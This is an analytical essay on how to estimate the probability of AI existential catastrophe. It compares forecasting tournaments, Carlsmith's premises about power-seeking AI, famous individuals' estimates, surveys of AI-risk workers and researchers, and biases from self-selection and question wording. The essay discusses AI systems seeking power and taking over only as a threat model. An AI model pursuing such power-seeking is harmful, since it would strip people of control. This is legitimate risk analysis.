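The tournament allows a more direct check on how much the speed of AI progress matters. After it ended, the institute asked participants for the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered gave a median of 1%, compared with 0.225% for the same people without that condition. For the experts, the figures were 6% and 2%. If one person held both of the superforecasters' median estimates, that person could give such AI at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by 2070. Raising that chance to 60% and changing nothing else would raise the person's extinction estimate to at least 0.6%, which would add about 0.9 points to the score. Raising it to 100% would add 1.3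 points.

The superforecasters' mistake about the speed of AI progress is a good reason to think that 0.38% is too low by their own reasoning, but correcting it doesn't raise their estimate to the experts'. Assuming that general AI arrives by 2070 narrows the gap between the two groups only from 1.9 percentage points to 1.6. Most of their disagreement is about what such systems would do and how people would respond, and a test score provides little evidence on either.

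The institute also compared individual participants, dividing them into four bands by short-run accuracy and looking at each band's forecasts of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and forecast risk were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This weakens both the claim that good forecasters see less risk and the claim that the people who were right about AI progress see more. It doesn't show that skill is irrelevant to long-range forecasts, because 38 questions are a small sample and few of them concerned AI. According to a commenter on the institute's announcement, some successful forecasters outside the tournament, including the group Samotsvety, give higher estimates than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that these examples were few and not chosen at random.

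On one measure of skill in the tournament, how well people predicted other participants' answers, the best performers gave lower probabilities of disaster. For AI extinction by 2100, the median was 0.088% for the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% for the top fifth of experts. Using 0.24% instead of the experts' 3% would lower the score by 2.2 points, but that top fifth consisted of five people. The superforecasters were also no better than the experts at predicting experts' answers. They were better only at predicting each other, and they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

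More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would be further evidence about the speed of AI. The catastrophe question will probably provide much less evidence. The superforecasters put the chance of no AI catastrophe by 2030 at 99.99% and the experts at 99.65%, so if none happens, the evidence would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.9999 ÷ 0.9965, or about 1.003.

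## Estimates from individuals and from people who work on AI risk

Many of the best-known probabilities of AI catastrophe are estimates by individuals rather than results from a survey or panel. Some people weigh everything they know and name a figure, while others split the catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities of those steps.

An estimate reached by overall judgment is quick to produce but hard to check. One example is Paul Christiano's estimate that 10% of the future's value is at stake in failing to align AI. According to Aird, Christiano warned that "if you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers". In a 2014 interview, the researcher Stuart Armstrong first gave humanity a two-thirds chance of surviving AI, then changed it to a half. Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps at least shows the reader where the final number came from. Joe Carlsmith's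 estimate is the best-known example of this method.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. And they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* he gave these probabilities in 2021, each assuming that the earlier premises are true:

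| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
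| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures, for the third and fifth premises, lower the total most. On the third, Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that wouldn't seek power under any circumstances, because current methods select for good behaviour without directly controlling a system's aims. But developers only need a system that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and he was much less sure how hard that would be. Testing might expose most of the dangerous systems before anyone deployed them. On the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of losing control of the world. Governments and companies might well react in time, as they did after nuclear accidents.

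Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to over 10%, without new figures for the premises. Small increases in the premises' probabilities are enough to double their product. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives 10.4%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, which corresponds to scale scores of 14 to 17.2.

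This layout lets readers replace the parts they disagree with. AI has advanced so far since 2021 that someone might now give the first premise 95%. If they keep the other premises the same, the total becomes 7.5% and the score rises by 0.3. But the other premises may need to change too. One reason Carlsmith gave for hope on the third premise was that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment, and a reader who expects such systems by 2030 can't rely on that reason.

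Rohin Shah assigned his own probabilities to Carlsmith's premises before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, then moved to about 4% after deciding that his number for the fourth premise was too low. He called the difference from Carlsmith's 5% tiny relative to the uncertainty.

Other reviewers' estimates were much further away. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists twelve reviews not written by superforecasters. Their estimates ranged from 0.00002%, given by the philosopher David Thorstad, to over 77%, given by Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI. The middle two estimates were 2% and 3.5%.

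Thorstad's score is 4.6, almost 11 points below Carlsmith's. Because the formula is logarithmic, that gap can be split among the premises:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Contribution to the gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible to build | 65% | 75% | −0.1 |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 20% | 1.2 |
| Safe versions much harder | 40% | 0.1% | 5.2 |
| Over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 30% | 0.7 |
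| Humanity disempowered | 40% | 0.5% | 3.8 |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 0.0 |

So the two philosophers don't disagree much about whether the technology is coming, or about how bad it would be to lose control of it. Five of the points depend on whether dangerous systems are much easier to build than safe ones. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, has since given a reason to doubt the whole argument. The argument relies on the idea that agents with very different goals would all find power useful, and he argues that none of the leading defences establishes a version of that idea strong enough to support the conclusion. That is a good reason to lower the probability of a premise from 40%. But a claim may be true even if nobody has shown that it is, so going as low as 0.1% seems to require something more.

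### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Soares (2021) accepts that the risk is at least 5% but calls that figure much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Soares objects partly to the method of multiplying the probabilities of a series of stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, named this the "multiple-stage fallacy", because almost anything looks unlikely if it is split into enough stages and each is given a moderate-sounding probability.

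Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses Donald Trump's first campaign as its example. The forecaster Nate Silver divided the Republican nomination into six stages and gave Trump about an even chance at each, which multiplies to under 2%. A low number may have been reasonable at the start, but the mistake was more likely in the later stages, because a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought and should get better than even odds on the fifth.

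Here is how that works with invented numbers. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, people handle AI badly and each of five steps towards catastrophe has an 80% chance. In the other, they handle it well and each step has a 20% chance. Seen from outside, every step looks like 50%, and five of those multiply to 3.1%. But the true answer is the average over the two worlds:

½ × 0.8⁵ + ½ × 0.2⁵ = 16.4%

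The score is 1.4 points higher than the one the careless product gives. Multiplication would give 16.4% if each step had the right conditional probability. By the fifth step that probability is about 80%, because four bad results in a row almost certainly mean that this is the badly run world. It's hard to make that adjustment honestly, because you have to imagine that much of what you now believe has turned out wrong.

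Carlsmith lists this problem himself, along with two others. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case every extra premise lowers the product. A catastrophe could also happen even if a premise is false, which makes his product a lower bound.

He replies that a short argument has its own bias, since it can hide how many things have to go wrong. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, almost the same as before. He admits that this is a weak test, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

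The opposite mistake is also possible. Soares thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If it needs six things and each has an 80% chance, humanity has a 26% chance of surviving, and the risk is 74%. If catastrophe is instead the outcome that needs six things, each with an 80% chance, the risk is 26%. Listing conditions for only one outcome tends to make that outcome look unlikely. Some experienced forecasters deliberately break questions into steps because they find that people usually overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

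A few people have given both probabilities for the premises and an overall estimate, so the effect can be roughly measured. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the twelve reviewers, gave probabilities for the premises that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The difference is 0.3 points. He mentioned the multiple-stage problem as a worry.

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to a group of superforecasters. Their medians for the premises multiply to 0.2%, while their median for the whole argument was 1%. Some of that gap may arise because medians needn't multiply consistently. They also gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Those two steps multiply to 2.4%. The later deadline explains part of the increase, but Yudkowsky would also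 predict higher estimates when the argument is split into fewer steps.

The bias therefore looks real, and perhaps amounts to a point or so. It can't explain why Thorstad and Carlsmith are almost 11 points apart after using the same six premises, and it doesn't explain the superforecasters' low total. The superforecasters gave each of the first three premises a higher probability than Carlsmith did, at 80%, 90% and 58%, but gave the last three only 25%, 5% and 40%. The 5% is their probability that $1 trillion of damage would grow into the loss of human control.

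Carlsmith said he had moved only somewhat in their direction. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he wasn't sure how far to trust them on questions this distant, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people are less worried than he is. He also thought the last premise was largely a question of ethics, on which a forecasting record gives no special authority.

### Well-known figures side by side

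Lists of famous people's probabilities circulate widely. They usually give names and percentages but often omit the outcome and date for each estimate, and some of the people listed never gave a percentage.

Yudkowsky, for example, is close to certain that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like present methods. His 2025 book with Soares is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A reader who accepts this conditional claim and sees a 60% chance that somebody builds such a system should enter 60%, for a score of 17.6.

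Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has said only that AI is less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid is. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million over a century, and another estimate in Aird's database is very close to his. If LeCun had a similar probability in mind for asteroids, his view gives a score below 6.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said at an Axios event in September 2025 that things had a 25% chance of going "really, really badly". He didn't define the phrase or give a date. In a BBC radio interview about human extinction within 30 years, Geoffrey Hinton said in December 2024 that he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, wrote in 2026 that AI takeover within ten years was about 35% likely.

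| Person | Outcome | Deadline | Year given | Estimate | Score if the loss is total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 2021 | Over 77% | Over 17.8 |
| Yudkowsky | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superintelligence | None | 2025 | Near certain | Depends on the chance of building it |
| Shlegeris | AI takeover | About 2036 | 2026 | 35% | 17.1 |
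| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 2025 | 25% | 16.8 |
| Hinton | Human extinction | About 2054 | 2024 | 10–20% | 16.0–16.6 |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 2022 | Over 10% | Over 16.0 |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 2120 | 2020 | 10% | 16.0 |
| LeCun | Human extinction | None | By 2024 | Less than from an asteroid | Below about 6 |
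| Thorstad | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 2021 | 0.00002% | 4.6 |

The scores in the last column depend on its assumption. Shlegeris has said he mostly agrees with Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a quarter of takeovers would lead to extinction. On that view, a 35% chance of takeover means about a 9% chance of extinction, which gives a score of 15.9 for extinction alone. If Amodei's bad outcomes would on average destroy half of the future's value, his score falls from 16.8 to 16.2.

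The scores in the top seven rows are closer together than the percentages suggest. They span less than two points, excluding Yudkowsky's row, which has no single score. The larger gap is between these people and the two at the bottom, with almost nobody in the table in between. This gap reflects who becomes famous for a number more than what experts think. Most of Carlsmith's reviewers gave estimates that fall within it, including 0.4%, 0.5%, 2% and 3.5%. So did James Fodor, who responded to Ord's 10% in 2020 with an estimate of 0.05%, for a score of 11.4. Because Fodor had set out his steps, Shah could dispute particular inputs and arrive at a much higher figure.

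Ord asks readers not to treat his numbers as precise, since they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". Taken literally, that phrase means his 10% could be anything from about 3% to about 30%, which gives a score between 15 and 17. This range is usable for ranking problems, and it probably reflects the uncertainty better than the decimal places in the table.

### People who work on AI risk

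In the February 2026 survey of people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The mean of the 59 answers that respondents agreed to share was 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people said 70% or more.

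The survey's respondents were invited because they work on AI risk, so their answers don't represent expert opinion in general. The lowest answer, 5%, equals the median in Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers.

The median gives a score of 16.8 and the mean 17.1. But the question didn't mention AI as the cause, and one respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war following a collapse of civilisation. Most of the others probably had AI in mind, since the median respondent gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2033. Still, an analyst who enters the full 25% as AI risk includes some risk from other causes. If AI accounts for four fifths of the 25%, the right figure is 20%, which lowers the score by 0.2.

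The same people slightly favoured moving resources away from misaligned AI takeover. Their average rating was −0.14, where −2 meant "much less" and +2 meant "much more", though this came almost entirely from those who expected general AI after 2032. As a group, they strongly favoured more work on people using AI to seize power, at +0.78. A problem can score high on scale but low on neglectedness or solvability.

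*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) reports 75 replies from 135 researchers in AI safety and governance who were contacted in August 2020. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. For the next 50 years alone, the median was 5% and the mean was 12%. The survey defined existential catastrophe broadly, including misuse of AI and cases in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

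In May 2021, a member of MIRI's staff sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered. The first question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The second was how likely that outcome was to result from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

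The second survey got higher answers, which is odd because only the first counted misuse. The surveys went to overlapping but different groups, and answers varied widely by employer. In 2021, the median answer to the second question was 70% among respondents from MIRI and 26% among those from OpenAI. Five of the 27 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the earlier survey. Excluding MIRI respondents and everyone who named no employer lowers the 2021 mean from 40% to 28%, which is still above Clarke's 23%.

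The median was 10% in 2020 and 25% in 2026, but the question and the people surveyed both changed, so the increase doesn't show that the field has become more worried. All three medians score between 16 and 17, so a scale estimate based on the opinions of people in this field would have been about the same in any of those years.

### Using one person's number

The case for relying on an individual's estimate is strongest when that person has written down the reasoning, because readers who learn something new about how AI systems behave can then revise the estimate. They can find the relevant premise in Carlsmith's argument and change its probability. For example, someone who disagrees with Carlsmith's probability for the sixth premise can substitute the superforecasters' 40%, which lowers the total from 5.1% to 2.2% and the score by 0.7. Readers can't revise Grace's 5% this way because it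 is the median answer from more than a thousand people who had different things in mind.

A reader who relies on one person's estimate has no protection from that person's errors. Carlsmith reports that his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. That changes the scale score by two points, even though his evidence is the same. Averaging over many people would remove much of this noise, but not the mistakes they share. Aird warns that many of the people in his database had read one another's estimates or talked at length, and Carlsmith gives a similar warning about his own circle, which consists largely of people who are already concerned.

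Estimates also differ in whether they already take other people's views into account. Shah described his figure of about 5% as his opinion before adjusting for what others thought. Carlsmith tried to allow for outside doubts in his, including a general suspicion that detailed pictures of the future are usually wrong. An adjusted figure is better for an analyst who plans to use only one person's estimate, but unadjusted figures are better for combining several, because adjusted ones would count the same popular opinion more than once.

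The greatest danger in using one person's estimate is probably that analysts can choose the person whose number they want. The twelve people who reviewed Carlsmith's report had read the same document and mostly answered the same questions, yet an analyst who wants AI at the top of a ranking can cite Soares and give it 17.8, while one who wants it near the bottom can cite Thorstad and give it 4.6. Both can truthfully say that they relied on a careful thinker who had studied the argument in detail. One safeguard is to choose the person, and the reason for trusting them, before looking up the number. Another is to borrow only the list of premises, fill in the probabilities independently, as Shah did, and then see whose answer is closest.

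## Self-selection and non-response among people who give high estimates

Surveying a group stops an analyst from picking a favourite forecaster, but how people came to be in the group may still skew its estimates. The median person at the February 2026 summit on existential risk gave a 25% chance of extinction or disempowerment by 2100, while the median AI researcher in Katja Grace's survey gave 5%, a difference of 1.4 points on the scale score. The difference may arise because specialists know something that other researchers don't, or because worried people are more likely to become specialists.

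An opinion appears in a survey of a field only if the person who holds it enters the field, receives an invitation, responds, and is willing to put a number on the risk. These conditions don't all shift the survey's estimates in the same direction.

### Who enters the field

Self-selection into the field almost certainly pushes specialists' estimates up. People have little reason to spend a career preventing an AI catastrophe if they think the chance of one is one in a million, or to start now if they expect advanced AI in 2150. People who worry mainly about the harm AI is already doing often call themselves AI ethicists and go to different conferences.

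A commenter on *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compares quoting a survey of people who work on AI risk to quoting a survey of philosophers of religion. Most philosophers of religion are theists, but nobody should conclude that most philosophers are, because religious people are more likely to choose the subject.

Expected dates for advanced AI probably account for only a little of the effect. Among the summit's respondents, those who expected it sooner tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, which means that differences in expected dates account for roughly 6% of the variation in risk estimates. The figure could be higher for the wider public, since everyone in the survey expected at least a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2045.

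Superforecasters and AI researchers, the groups that people use for comparison, are also self-selected, so neither is a neutral sample of people who understand the question. A superforecaster who decides that the risk is high may leave general forecasting to work on it, which lowers the average estimate among those who stay. AI researchers have chosen a career building the technology, so they probably find it more promising than most people do, as a commenter on the AI Impacts announcement of Grace's 2023 results pointed out.

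People who enter the field then spend their working days looking for ways AI could go wrong, and far fewer people have a job looking for reasons it won't. Even an open-minded newcomer will therefore meet more and better-developed arguments that AI is dangerous than that it isn't. Critics add that safety researchers' jobs depend on the risk being high. Defenders reply that there are much easier ways to get money or fame. Both could be right, because a salary that didn't draw someone into the field may still make it harder for them to conclude that the field isn't needed.

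### Who gets an invitation

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, criticised the summit survey soon after its results came out. According to Kulveit, the organisers chose invitees partly for their shared views, gave them memos by prominent people who held those views, polled them, and presented the answers as the opinion of the field's leaders. Kulveit guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

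The organiser who replied accepted that the guests leaned that way, as one would expect at an event about existential risk. Some of the talks and the most popular memos had stressed the danger of people using AI to seize power, and attendees then said this danger deserved more resources. But the organiser pointed out that attendees' own votes had soon determined which memos were prominent, and thought, without having full data, that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them.

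Kulveit's complaint about the memos is more relevant to the questions on resources than to the 25%. Nothing in the exchange indicates that reading the memos raised anyone's estimate of the total risk. The guest list could have affected that estimate, but it's hard to say in which direction. Another commenter named several schools of thought outside the summit's main circle, including people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of the listed groups were decently represented. More guests from MIRI would probably have raised the median and more academics lowered it.

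Organisers have less influence when they invite everybody who meets a fixed rule, as Grace's team did, though they still choose the rule.

### Who answers

According to the theory behind *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, non-response distorts a survey's results when the topic affects people's decision to take part. People interested in the topic should then answer more often than others, and paying everyone to take part should narrow the gap. *Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics* (2026) cites several earlier studies that link interest in a topic to taking part. A survey about AI catastrophe may well have this kind of non-response bias.

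Grace's team paid respondents and did not mention risk in the invitation. The invitation did include the researchers' names and affiliations, with links to earlier rounds, so recipients could have found out more. In 2022 Grace tried different combinations of names and logos, including MIRI's, and saw no consistent effect on response rates, though she says in the AI Impacts FAQ that this wasn't a careful experiment.

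Although the invitation was vague, people who opened the survey could see questions before deciding whether to answer. Of the 3,270 who opened it, 492 left without answering anything. They could have seen three pages at most, and only the third mentions extinction. Suppose all 492 left because they found the subject silly, and would have given an "extremely bad" outcome less than 5%. In this worst case, the share of people giving it at least 5% would drop from 58% to 49% and the median would fall just below 5%, which would barely change the score.

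About 95% of people who answered at least one question finished the survey. Grace considers the case where the least worried 5% quit early and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer that is now at about the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

This rules out serious bias from people quitting partway through, but we learn much less from it about the 85% who never answered. Grace argues that if many people had stayed away because they expected questions about extinction, more of those who started would have quit when they reached those questions. That is some evidence, though people who had started also had a $50 payment as a reason to finish.

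*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* uses public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Neither gap can have had much effect on the headline result, because industry and academic researchers gave the same median for extinction, 5%, and women made up only about a tenth of each sample. Researchers in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Respondents who took their first degree there gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America, so correcting for the lower response rate in Asia would raise the estimate.

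The comparison rules out a large bias from differences in these traits, but among people who share them, views on AI risk could still affect who responds. Two professors in the same city with the same number of citations may disagree completely about AI risk, and public records won't show which one is worried.

Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. They are unlikely to have taken part because of strong feelings about it, yet their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. About a tenth of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the subject. Even if they also gave the highest answers to the question about an "extremely bad" outcome, removing them would leave the median for that question at 5%.

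Alarmed enthusiasts therefore didn't produce the 5% median. They could still have raised the mean, which is much more sensitive to high answers. This test also can't show whether sceptics stayed away.

There is little evidence about those sceptics. One of them, Thomas Dietterich, declined because of the questions. Margaret Mitchell told Scientific American that she ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. In 2024 Grace's team gave tens of thousands of people a link for explaining why they didn't want to take part. Twelve replied, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from the research, such as calls to slow down AI.

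On that slim basis, Grace says that refusals of this kind might account for about 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts the figure is that high. If it is 10%, all of those people would have put the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome below 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, then the share giving at least 5% falls from 58% to 53% and the median stays at 5%.

### Correcting for unequal response

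Suppose 10% of a population puts the risk at 30%, and everyone else puts it at 2%. The true mean is:

0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%

Now suppose the concerned people are three times as likely to answer a survey. For every 3 answers from them there will be 9 from everyone else, so they make up a quarter of the sample instead of a tenth. The survey's mean is:

0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 2% = 9%

The score based on the mean rises from 15.4 to 15.9, or by about 0.55 points before rounding. The median is 2% in both the population and the survey. Other response gaps give these results:

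| How many times as often the concerned answer | Their share of the sample | Survey mean | Survey median | Error in score from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4.8% | 2% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 14% | 6% | 2% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 25% | 9% | 2% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 53% | 16.7% | 30% | 1.1 |

The bias does not change the median until concerned people are a majority of the sample, at which point the median jumps to 30%. Real opinions are more spread out than in this example, so a real median would move more gradually.

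An analyst who has a guess for the response gap can run the calculation backwards. If a share s of the sample is concerned, and concerned people answer k times as often as others, their true share of the population is:

c = s ÷ (s + k(1 − s))

Paul Christiano roughly estimated the effect of non-response in the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, replying to a critic who distrusted the 15% response rate. About 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. If people with that view were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 18%, which Christiano rounded to 20%. If they were 1.5 times as likely, it would be 31%.

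Christiano thought a threefold gap in response rates was implausibly large, because the invitation was about AI progress in general and even the largest demographic differences in response were only about 1.5-fold. The critic replied that many medical journals won't publish surveys with response rates below 60%, and that two friends who were computer science professors had a different impression of their colleagues' views. Grace defended the survey's response rate by saying that surveys with over 20,000 invitations typically get about 10%. The critic had suggested paying a smaller random sample $100 each, but Grace said the team had tried $100 the year before and, if anything, fewer people had responded.

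The overall response rate doesn't appear in the formula. The error depends only on who is missing, so a survey that 15% of people answer can be unbiased. But a high response rate limits how large the gap can be. In the example, a 15% response rate is compatible with a threefold gap, because 37.5% of the concerned people and 12.5% of the others could have answered. If 60% of the population had answered, the gap could have been at most 1.8-fold, even if every concerned person had taken part.

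Grace's 5% median is more vulnerable to this bias than one might conclude from her tests. In her survey, 58% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 5%. If these people were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up only half of the population, and at any higher ratio the true median would be below 5%. But a true median of 2% would lower the score by only 0.8 points, so even a serious bias here wouldn't make AI a minor problem.

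### Who is willing to give a number

Sceptics often decline to give a figure, which removes low numbers from the lists that circulate. Yann LeCun, for example, compared the risk with that of an asteroid but didn't give a percentage. Someone who thinks the whole scenario is confused may feel that even 0.01% concedes too much. The evidence for this pattern is mostly anecdotal, though, and non-response removes some high estimates too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose estimate is among the highest, has urged people not to use "p(doom)".

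Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, suspects a bias in the opposite direction. In a 2021 discussion of Joe Carlsmith's 5% estimate, he accused people and organisations concerned about AI of habitually publishing low numbers. One example was a 2017 80,000 Hours page that put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. Bensinger believed that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would have given more than 10%. He argued that people sound like sober scientists when they give a low number and like cranks when they give a high one. He compared this with experts who played down their worries early in the Covid pandemic.

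Rohin Shah doubted the 80% claim and offered to bet against it. Bensinger then tested it with the two-question survey of AI risk researchers described earlier. In *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger (2021) reports that 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers from those five organisations (58%) answered the first question with a probability above 10%. He called this "a far cry" from his prediction and said it cast some doubt on the original claim, though opinions may have shifted since 2017.

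A weaker version of the charge still holds, because most of these researchers gave a number above the top of 80,000 Hours' range. But their question was broader. It covered any drastic loss of the future's value and had no 100-year limit. Only 38% of the people Bensinger contacted had replied, and he warned that some may have known his views and adjusted their answers. MIRI staff made up about 15% of those invited and 19% of the respondents who named an employer. The difference is reassuringly small, but 17 of the 44 respondents didn't name an employer.

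One person who took Clarke's survey in 2020 offered some first-hand support for Bensinger's suspicion. They remembered feeling uneasy about giving 65% when respected colleagues would probably say 10%. They had also noticed themselves quoting lower numbers for the arrival of advanced AI to people who might find high ones off-putting. If this were common, anonymous surveys should produce higher estimates than signed public statements. Consistent with this, Michael Aird found that Bensinger's results were about the fourth highest of roughly 15 estimates in his database. But three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower estimates, and Aird remained puzzled.

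Someone who believes the probability is 20% but publishes 10% lowers their own score by 0.6 points. That is slightly more than a threefold response gap adds in the example above, so an analyst who corrects only for the biases that raise estimates could easily overcorrect.

### Discounting specialists without discarding them

People may study AI risk because they already believe in it, or come to believe in it by studying it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with the field's basic ideas. Only 21% of all the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea about power-seeking that Thorstad criticises. Both explanations fit these results, as well as the higher median estimate among AI researchers who had thought a lot about the subject. The same pattern appears among nuclear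 experts, who also rate their own field's risk higher.

Ignoring everyone who chose to study a danger would leave only people who haven't looked into it closely. Few people would ignore epidemiologists' views on pandemics because they were interested in disease before they trained. But it seems right to give somewhat less weight to the estimates of specialists in AI catastrophe, because they can't check their main prediction until it's too late, while epidemiologists regularly see outbreaks that can prove them wrong.

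Studying AI risk doesn't raise everyone's estimate much, at least over eight weeks, since the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project barely changed their estimates. But the organisers had chosen them for their scepticism, so they are as unrepresentative as the specialists.

A simple way to discount is to decide how much of the gap between specialists and a comparison group comes from selection, and remove only that part. If u is the fraction due to selection, the adjusted score is:

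S = S(comparison) + (1 − u) × (S(specialists) − S(comparison))

For example, the summit's 25% and the AI researchers' 5% give these results, ignoring the differences between the two questions:

| Share of the gap due to selection | Adjusted score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 | 25% |
| A quarter | 16.4 | 17% |
| Half | 16.1 | 11% |
| Three quarters | 15.7 | 7.5% |
| All | 15.4 | 5% |

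Nobody knows the right value of u, but the choice can change the score by at most 1.4 points. With the superforecasters' 0.38% as the comparison, the choice of u could change the score by 3.6 points, so the choice of comparison group may matter more than the size of the discount. The analyst should also check whether a specialist has already made this adjustment. A member of 80,000 Hours' staff, speaking personally, said that worries about groupthink among specialists were part of the reason their estimate was around 5%. Discounting that figure again would count the same worry twice.

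Better data could replace the guess. A training programme in AI safety could ask all its applicants for an estimate before selecting any, then ask them again some years later, including those it turned down and those who had since left the field. It could also survey similar people who never applied, at both times, to see how opinion was changing elsewhere. Suppose the future specialists start at 10% and rise to 20%, while the people who never applied start at 3% and rise to 4%. The groups were already 1.0 points apart on the scale before anyone entered the field. The specialists' estimates then rose by 0.6 points and the others' by 0.25, so working in the field accounts for at most the 0.35-point difference.

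No published study appears to have done this for AI risk. The Harvard survey recorded opinions before and after a single event, but everyone in it had chosen to attend. Even a long study wouldn't settle whether the specialists had learned something true or had come to agree with their colleagues. Comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected would help isolate the effect of joining. Asking both groups which arguments or results had changed their minds would give outsiders something to check.

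## How question wording and answer format change the answers

The same group of people can give very different estimates when the question changes. When the Forecasting Research Institute changed how it asked members of the public about extinction, the scale score moved by more than eleven points.

The institute's 2023 report on its forecasting tournament includes a survey of 912 college graduates. They gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI when asked for percentages. In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to state the chance of each outcome as "1 in X". It first showed them ten examples, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

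| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1-in-X, after examples | How many times lower | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 | 11.8 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 | 11.6 |

The 5% figure is for extinction from any cause and the 1 in 30 million figure is for extinction from AI, so the result is not a fall from one to the other, as people sometimes report. An analyst who relied on this public sample would score AI 14.6 or 3.0, depending on the version.

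The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that at least one version must be wrong by several factors of ten. The odds version looks too low. Its estimate of 1 in 15 million covers every cause of extinction, yet it is less than a tenth of Toby Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets alone, even after adjusting for its shorter period. The percentages may also be too high, because members of the public who did better on the tournament's short-range questions tended to give lower estimates of long-term risk.

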